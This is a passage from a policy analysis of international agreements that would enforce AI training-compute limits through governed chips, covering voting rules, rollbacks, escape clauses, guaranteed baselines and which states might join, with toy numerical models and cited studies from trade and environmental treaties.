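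Repairs might be harder politically. Most of Compound's and Juno's members wanted the same thing, because a failure would make everyone's tokens less valuable. States are rivals, and one of them may benefit from the mistake. Suppose a drafting error restricts a type of chip that only D uses. If every change needs all five signatures, A can keep the error in force by refusing to sign the correction, or demand a concession in return for signing. Under the 3-of-5 rule, D and E need only one more state, but A, B and C may prefer the mistaken version to the one they meant to pass.

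D and E also could not keep using the old rules, because those rules would expire for everyone. In Ethereum's case, the minority who rejected the rewrite could keep using the old ledger for as long as they liked.

### A notice period

The members could require a fixed delay between the vote and a new rule taking effect. During that time, companies could finish or redesign their work, and governments could look for errors and ask for changes. Chip owners would often get some delay anyway, because old rulesets stay valid until they expire, but its length would depend on when the vote was held.

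The drawback is that developers can still use the old rule during the notice period. With 30 days' notice, 10,000 H100s at a third of peak speed could perform about $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so D's company could easily complete the run that the vote was meant to prevent. To stop a cluster of that size from starting and finishing a run above the new limit, the notice period could last no more than three and a half days, or about eight hours for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

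Compound and Juno also suggest that waiting does little good if nobody uses the new rule in the meantime. The members could run the rule on a small, random share of the chips in every country and see what breaks. The owners of those chips would bear its burden early, so the others might have to compensate them.

Fixing a faulty rule should be faster than passing a new one. After Compound's error, one member suggested a rollback mechanism that would quickly reverse a faulty proposal. For chips, the guarantee processors could keep the previous ruleset and restore it if enough signers asked within, say, a month. A rollback should need as many signatures as it takes to block a new rule, $n-k+1$, so that the states that lost the vote could not cancel the result unless a supporter changed its mind. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a rollback would need two signatures, compared with four for an ordinary update.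 Under a 3-of-5 rule, it would need three, the same as an ordinary update, but the states would not have to spend time drafting a new ruleset. If every update needed all five states, any one of them could restore the old rules alone. That would make a typing error easy to fix, but it would also let a state agree to a new limit and then lift it for everybody two weeks later.

### Restrictions that lapse

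The members could also give each new restriction an end date. The limit would return to $10^{25}$ FLOP after six months unless enough states voted to keep it at $10^{24}$. A mistaken restriction would then expire even if the members could not agree on how to correct it. An end date differs from an update lifetime, after which the chips lock or fall back to stricter rules.

But a good restriction would lapse just as easily. Suppose that A, B and C have an 80% chance of staying united at each renewal. Their restriction would have only a 41% chance of surviving four renewals, or just over two years. D's company could also prepare its data and chips in advance and start its run on the day the restriction lapsed. If every state had a veto, any one of them could end the restriction by refusing to renew it.

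An end date therefore suits a precaution that members adopt before they understand a risk, such as a halt after an unexplained incident. It is less suitable for a rule against a known danger, because the danger remains after the rule expires.

### An exemption that costs something

Trade agreements commonly include an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why a state must have to give something up to use such a clause. They also consider end dates and planned renegotiation, which they think are more burdensome than escape clauses and therefore less common.

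In the model, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low. In each period, domestic companies press their government for protection, and this pressure varies unpredictably. Each government knows how much pressure it faces at home but not how much the other faces. It can keep the agreement, use the escape clause and pay a penalty $k$, or cheat, which ends cooperation for good.

Let $B$ be what a government would gain in this period by raising tariffs, let $k$ be the penalty the clause sets for doing so, and let $K$ be the largest penalty the government would pay rather than cheat and lose all future cooperation. If $B$ is less than $k$, the government keeps the agreement. If $B$ is larger than $k$, and $k$ is no more than $K$, the government pays the penalty and returns to cooperation afterwards. If $k$ is higher than $K$, the clause is useless, and a government under extreme pressure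 cheats.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 5 to D, and breaking the training limit is worth 1 in an ordinary year, 3 in a bad year and 8 in a crisis.

| Price of an exemption | Ordinary year | Bad year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | Complies | Complies | Leaves |
| 0.5 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| 2 | Complies | Pays | Pays |
| 4 | Complies | Complies | Pays |
| 6 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

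At a price of 0.5, D is exempt all the time and the limit means nothing. At 6, D is no more likely to stay than if there were no exemptions. A price of 4 keeps D inside during a crisis and bound by the limit the rest of the time. (The example holds the value of cooperation at 5, although it would fall if other states used their exemptions often.)

Rosendorff and Milner support the theory with examples and leave a proper test to others. Under the main escape clause in GATT, a government that protects an industry has to compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Anti-dumping duties, which a government imposes on imports it considers unfairly cheap, require no compensation. Between 1975 and 1990, American industries and officials began 92 cases under the national version of the escape clause, and 13 industries won protection. Governments worldwide have used anti-dumping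 rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These figures cover different places and periods, but they fit the prediction that states use an escape clause more often when they give up less to do so.

A government in the model can cheat whenever it likes, but D would first have to tamper with its chips or make new ones. While leaving is that hard, the members could demand more in return for an exemption without driving D out. They would have to demand less as D built up its own chip industry.

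### How chips could apply an escape clause

Each state might have two exemptions every five years. To use one, its government would sign a numbered certificate with its own key, and the chips in that country would then apply a limit of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for 30 days. No other state would have to agree. For every operation above the normal limit, the chips would deduct two operations from the country's computing allowance for the following year. The signing device would not issue a third certificate within the same five years.

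In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international institution only has to confirm that a government has paid the penalty and tell the others. Here the chips would also collect the payment. Limiting the number of exemptions also helps with a problem studied in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004), that only a government itself knows how much pressure it is under. D could exaggerate its difficulties, but nobody would need to judge them, because using an exemption would leave D with one fewer for the next crisis.

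It would be hard to set the right deduction. A run at the higher limit would take $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations from the later allowance of D's country, or about two weeks' work for 10,000 H100s at a third of peak speed. A company that expected to gain a lasting lead would gladly accept that. A government can also remove a temporary tariff, but a model that D trained during its 30 days would still exist afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner mention that the SALT arms agreements had no escape clause. A training limit resembles a trade rule if its purpose is to keep competition fair, but it is closer to arms control if a single run could be catastrophic.

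Exemptions might also fail in an emergency. The members would have to define them in advance, so an exemption for training runs would not help a country that needed its chips for another forbidden purpose, such as defending its networks against an attack. A state might also have already used both of its exemptions. In a war or a panic about a rival outside the agreement, several states might use theirs in the same month, and the limit would fail when it mattered most. Rosendorff and Milner assume that pressures in different countries are unrelated, which is easier to accept for tariffs than for dangerous training runs, though they say their main result would hold even if the pressures were related.

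The members could let three states cancel an exemption that looked too dangerous. But D could then no longer count on the exemption, because A, B and C could cancel it for the same reasons that led them to outvote D.

### A minimum that nobody can vote away

In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, the baseline ruleset that chips fall back to would always permit some computation, which could also limit how much harm any vote could do. A device could run anything if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with a slow enough network. Authorities could also permanently approve particular uses, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare these permissions to a bill of rights.

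The baseline would protect D's hospitals and small laboratories from a typing error or a hostile majority, and would make a failed negotiation less of an emergency. It would do little for the company that wanted to train a frontier model. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

A guaranteed baseline would stop the members from forbidding what it allowed, even if they later had good reason to. Suppose it guarantees runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP, and better software halves the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three and a half years, a guaranteed run could do what took more than $10^{24}$ FLOP at the time of the vote. A model that once looked safe might also turn out to have a dangerous use. If the members could amend the baseline in such cases, a majority could also amend it for worse reasons. They might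 require every member's signature to amend it, but then one state could block a necessary amendment.

Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger protection called a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version would let owners decline any update they disliked. D would never have to fear a later vote, but A, B and C could not have lowered the limit after the incident that alarmed them.

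### Flexibility that nobody announces

All four remedies are public, and the members have to agree on them beforehand. Much of the flexibility in ordinary treaties is informal and unannounced, because a government can delay quietly and the others can choose not to ask why. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, describes similar flexibility in private contracts. People keep working together partly because they write terms they know no court would enforce, leave others vague on purpose and overlook breaches.

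An exemption written into code cannot replace quiet tolerance. If D signs a certificate, its rivals learn that it is under pressure, and its own companies learn that they can win an exemption by complaining. Cryptography might hide which state had used an exemption, but a chip would still need a rule that allowed it. Quiet tolerance is most useful in situations that nobody planned for, when an official can decide that applying the rule would be foolish and the other states can decide not to object.

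States could keep some of this discretion by leaving particular decisions to people. Sklaroff describes electronic data interchange, which companies have used since the 1970s to exchange orders and invoices by computer. It worked well partly because managers could still change terms and make concessions to keep a customer. In a chip agreement, officials who issued short operating licences could similarly overlook a minor breach or keep a hospital running during a legal dispute. But they could also favour their friends, and D would again depend on the goodwill of the states that had outvoted it.

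## Would automatic enforcement make states more or less willing to join?

The examples so far assume that D is already a member. Before joining, D's government has to decide whether to let other states change the rules on its companies' chips. Automatic enforcement gives D more confidence that A, B and C will keep to a limit, but it also makes D's own promise harder to escape.

### The fear of being the only one bound

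Reinsberg expects guaranteed execution to attract some governments, because they could rely on one another's promises and bind their own successors.

But Reinsberg warns that the same guarantee could make commitments weaker. A state that knows it will be punished for breaking a promise may promise only what it was going to do anyway. If the obligations are demanding, it may not join. Powerful states, whose behaviour matters most, would be especially likely to stay out. A group could therefore get every state to join by setting a limit far above any training run that companies were planning, then lose its most important members when it proposed a lower one.

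Reinsberg sees only two ways to get powerful states to join. The members could give them a collective procedure for getting out of commitments, which is hard to write into code, or offer them extra benefits, such as binding promises from companies to share the costs. Reinsberg does not test this theoretical argument.

A state might also stay out for fear of the one-sided failure that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which a rival secretly frees its own chips. Their model of two rivals can show how reliable the chips would have to be. As before, winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival would comply with an ordinary treaty. If the rival cheated, A would notice early enough to keep a 30% chance of winning the race. Joining the treaty is then worth

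$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3) \approx 0.88.$$

If the rival escaped a ruleset instead, A might have only a 10% chance of winning, because its own chips would hold it back. A would then prefer the ruleset to the treaty only if it saw at least an 86% chance that the mechanism would hold. At 83%, A would believe that chips prevent more cheating than a treaty does and would still choose the treaty. (Both are better than racing from the start, which is worth about 0.68 if the two sides are evenly matched.)

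### A state that expects to lose most votes

Even perfectly reliable chips would not reassure a state that expected the others to keep outvoting it. The five-state voting example, which builds on Maggi and Morelli's model, can show how much this matters. A supporter still gains 0.6 when a proposal passes, and an opponent loses 0.8. Suppose D supports only 30% of proposals, each of the other four supports 80%, and all five decide independently.

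Under the 3-of-5 rule, a proposal that D supports has a 97% chance of passing, and one that D opposes has an 82% chance. If chips enforce every result, D can expect

$$0.3 \times 0.973 \times 0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.819 \times 0.8 \approx -0.28$$

from each decision, so it should stay out. Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if all five support it, and D can expect

$$0.3 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.6 \approx 0.07.$$

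Now suppose that an ordinary treaty uses the 3-of-5 rule, and that an outvoted state can delay and reinterpret the decision until it loses only 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the action still goes ahead, membership is worth about 0.06 to D. Quiet noncompliance is then almost as valuable to D as a veto. (In Maggi and Morelli's main model, by contrast, a single refusal defeats the action.)

The other states can evade decisions too, so D gains less from the votes it wins. The table shows the average value of each decision to D and to each of the other four.

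| Arrangement | D | Each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, enforced by chips | −0.28 | 0.34 |
| Unanimity | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 of 5, losers evade, winners lose nothing | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 3 of 5, losers evade, winners lose a third of their gains | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 5, losers evade, winners lose half of their gains | −0.03 | 0.20 |

D no longer benefits from joining once evasion destroys more than about 34% of what it wins. The other four states prefer automatic enforcement by chips once evasion destroys more than about 17%. Between those two figures, the other four want automatic enforcement, but D will join only without it. Under majority rule, D never prefers the chips, however much the others cheat, because it loses too many votes.

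An escape clause could replace some of the flexibility that D gives up. But even if using exemptions had no downside, D would need them for about 62% of the decisions it lost to break even, and the other members would probably not accept that. They could instead offer D something worth at least 0.28 per decision, such as chips it could not get any other way.

The example treats staying out as worth zero. If D's security improved whenever the others restrained themselves, D could get that benefit without joining, and the members would have to offer more to get D to join.

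### Which treaties governments have joined

Environmental treaties provide a rough test of whether governments avoid strict agreements. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They recorded from each text whether it had numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and other features, then estimated how each feature affected the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

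| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Countries seem to have been discouraged from joining by specific numerical targets, but not by the prospect of enforcement. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP is such a target.

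The result for enforcement offers only limited reassurance. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, not whether it worked, and they say they cannot fully rule out that most such provisions exist only on paper. If so, governments would have no reason to stay out of a treaty over penalties they never expected to face. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from a 22% fall in ratifications to a 44% rise.

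The data also include only finished treaties, so they would miss any talks that governments abandoned because somebody proposed serious enforcement. The figure for assistance may be very large partly because many treaties with aid for poor countries are major UN conventions, which might have attracted most countries anyway. Every ratification counts equally, but an agreement on AI chips could have a hundred members and still fail without the United States.

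Spilker and Koubi studied the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with "hard" legal features, and less likely to ratify when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. The supermajority finding matters for chips because a legislature that approved a ruleset would give up its usual chance to soften later decisions when it implemented them. Opponents would therefore have good reason to fight hardest over the original treaty.

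The effect of strict rules on membership may also depend on whether all members must follow the same ones. Bernauer and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Gilligan in which deeper cooperation reduces membership only if all members must set their policy at the same level. A single limit on training runs meets that condition. The members could avoid this by giving D a higher limit or a longer transition. They would then have to agree on who deserved special treatment and ensure that each chip enforced the right country's rules.

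Trade provides some evidence that governments can be more willing to join an agreement if they are able to suspend their commitments. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied anti-dumping laws, the main way World Trade Organization members temporarily depart from their promises. States that had such a law were significantly more likely to join the organisation. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

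It is hard to tell whether anti-dumping laws lead states to join or the reverse, because a government that plans to join may pass one to prepare for membership. Kucik and Reinhardt find that joining does make states more likely to adopt such a law. They correct for this statistically, so their conclusion depends on how well the corrections separate the two effects. If they are right, D might accept a lower training limit in return for a good escape clause. But an anti-dumping law lets a government decide for itself when to protect an industry, and an exemption that chips would recognise would probably be much narrower.

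### What American officials said they would sign

An experiment can avoid some of these selection problems by describing the same agreement with and without enforcement. *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2015) reports such an experiment with 95 American policy professionals. The participants averaged 22 years of relevant experience and included former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives.

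Each participant read about a trade agreement. A random half read that an independent mechanism would promptly remove some of the benefits for any country that broke the rules, and the others read that there was no formal punishment. They then rated the probability that they would sign on a five-point scale, with each point covering 20 percentage points. Next, they learned of a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to meet its obligations, and answered again.

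The share of participants who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 64% before the warning to 37% after it. The average answer fell by 0.74 points on the scale, or about 15 percentage points. Enforcement made the fall only about 3 percentage points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that the participants disliked making a promise their country might break, even when no formal penalty would follow. They also report that in related work, before any warning about default, enforcement made participants more willing to join.

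This supports the argument for reassurance, but a sample of 95 people cannot rule out a real deterrent effect. In one regression, the estimated effect of enforcement after the warning ranges from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 3. The participants were all Americans recruited through professional networks, and their decisions were hypothetical. They all read that a breach could damage the country's credibility, which may have made the formal penalty seem less important.

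The more patient participants, who preferred to wait for a larger cash prize, reacted more strongly to the risk of default. Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain this with a model in which breaking an agreement ends cooperation for good. Suppose that cooperation is worth 3 a year, a breach brings 5 in the year it happens and nothing afterwards, and staying out is worth 1 a year. Suppose also that two leaders each expect to break the agreement in its third year. The more patient leader, who values each year at 90% of the one before, stays out because joining brings 9.75 and staying out brings 10. The less patient leader, who values each year at 80% of the one before, joins because joining brings 8.6 and staying out brings 5.

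Chips could change this calculation. If they kept the country compliant in the third year at a loss of 4, and cooperation then continued, joining would be worth about 24 to the patient leader. Automatic enforcement might therefore attract a government that doubts it could pass a law or train enough inspectors, but it would not attract one that fears a crisis in which compliance would be ruinous.

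The experiment did not test this directly, because its enforcement mechanism punished a country after a breach rather than preventing it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues had tested a version with automatic enforcement on several officials involved in American trade policy. The officials considered it implausible in any foreseeable trade agreement, so the final survey left it out.

### When some players can stay outside

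States also care about who else will join. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, using experimental games in which people can contribute money to a common pool that benefits everyone. Each player does best by keeping their money while the others contribute. The players could first create an institution to punish members who did not contribute, and the theory predicted that they might do so even if it covered only some players.

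For example, suppose that four players have 20 units each, and every unit put into a shared pool pays 0.4 to each player. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three bind themselves to contribute everything, the pool of 60 pays 24 to each player. Each member ends up with 24, and the outsider, who also keeps the original 20, ends up with 44. The members are still better off than they would be without the institution, so under standard theory they may create it even though the outsider gains more.

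In an experiment described in a working paper by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), groups created institutions, which increased both cooperation and the group's earnings. But players were unwilling to create an institution when some of them could free ride. These players gave up a gain for themselves because others would have gained more.

Governments may behave differently from laboratory players. Groups that choose to create an institution may also be more cooperative to begin with, so their success does not show that imposing one on a reluctant group would work as well. Still, the result suggests that A, B and C might refuse to install governed chips if D stayed outside, even if a limit on just the three would make them safer. Governments worried about an AI race would have a further reason to refuse, because D's advantage could threaten their security.

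### The leading AI powers

Aarne and Petrie treat joining as another round of the same choice between cooperating and racing, except that one side may start well ahead. Suppose the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race. With the values used above, racing would be worth $1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.08$, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an agreement. The United States would prefer to join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%.

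A rival with a 20% chance of winning could expect only 0.27 from the race, so it could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader and still do better than by racing. Aarne and Petrie suggest this approach, but such an agreement would no longer treat the two sides equally, and the weaker government would have to defend it at home.

A leading power would also rather limit how it uses AI than how much it develops. It might promise not to build systems that could destroy another country's nuclear forces, while keeping the economic benefits of its lead. Aarne and Petrie call such a promise a sovereignty guarantee. It would be extremely hard to verify, since inspectors might eventually have to watch a country's entire research system for unforeseen weapons. A limit on training runs is easier to check but takes away more of the leader's advantage.

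There is no diplomatic evidence yet that either the United States or China would accept such a limit. The two countries agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026 and reached an understanding on military strikes in November, but as described publicly, neither agreement commits them to put shared controls in chips.

### Powers that are falling behind

A country that is losing the AI race has more reason to want rules that last, because the leader might agree to an ordinary treaty now and abandon it once its lead was secure. The leader could not suddenly change a ruleset alone. Aarne and Petrie think this could help keep the peace, because a state that is still militarily strong but falling behind in AI might otherwise be tempted to use its strength while it can.

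Such a state should bargain early. If it accepts only a promise about weapons foreseeable today, it may be hopelessly behind in technology and wealth by the time someone invents a new one. It would then have much less to offer in return for a wider agreement.

However, a state also has to trust the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, which the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, proposed requiring such chips to verify their location. It did not propose a shared ruleset or give other governments any control over the mechanism.

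China's complaint was therefore about controls that a rival might operate alone. It suggests that China would want to inspect every part of a mechanism that also needed China's signature, but it doesn't show that China would reject one. Such suspicion has some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

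They suggest that rival blocs could design the security hardware together and justify each choice to one another. If the blocs could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures, one inside the other. A hidden flaw in one bloc's part alone would then not defeat the system. Third countries could trust it too, as long as they did not think the two blocs were colluding.

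This would help with secret flaws but not with open disagreements about the rules. It could also make accidental shutdowns more likely, because a fault in either processor might lock the device.

### Chip producers

Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could block an agreement by refusing to cooperate, even if they had few large AI companies. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, would therefore have a strong claim to a vote.

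States with chip factories would also have to accept unusual intrusion. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing foreign representatives in the factories, installing security cameras and checking staff for links to intelligence agencies. Some machines might be locked so that they could make only the approved guarantee processor until an international representative authorised another design. A government that regarded its chip industry as a national asset might find these conditions harder to accept than a limit on training runs.

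After the Chinese complaint, Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued publicly that they should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit the switches. It also had a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers. Voting on the rules would not remove the security risk Nvidia described, since a flaw in the enforcement mechanism could still let an attacker disable many chips.

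Companies might object less if the rule covered all their competitors. If only Nvidia had to install the mechanism, some customers would buy Huawei chips instead. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplicating the security parts raises their cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, an increase of $2,000 for a $40,000 chip.

### Countries that only buy chips

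A country that makes neither advanced chips nor frontier models might join only because it could not get chips otherwise. In the voting example, D would accept the 3-of-5 rule if access to chips was worth more than 0.28 per decision. Such a country's membership would be weak evidence that it supported the rules, and it might leave when another supplier offered chips without them.

Evidence on assistance in environmental treaties suggests that benefits can attract such countries more effectively than weak enforcement does. Aarne and Petrie describe one benefit that chips could make more reliable. A leading country could share an advanced AI model that would run only on governed devices, with safeguards that the recipient could not remove. The recipient could use the model privately, and the leading country could not take it back. That would be a stronger promise than ordinary internet access,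 which a company or its government can cut off at any time.

Buyers also have to consider what would happen without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that if major governments become convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will try to control it anyway. The United States already restricts and monitors chip exports. A small country might therefore have to choose between rules that several governments must sign and licences that Washington controls alone. It might prefer the rules even if it had no vote itself, especially if the signers were rivals unlikely to agree on a rule aimed at that country.

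States could also join in stages. Aarne and Petrie consider a scenario in which the members first put restricted chips only in data centres that run approved models. They would pause frontier research after a serious incident, then gradually move it onto restricted chips as they learned which kinds of work were safe. A government could test the mechanism this way while most of its computing still ran on older hardware. But as that hardware wore out, more of the country's computing would come under rules that the other members could change.
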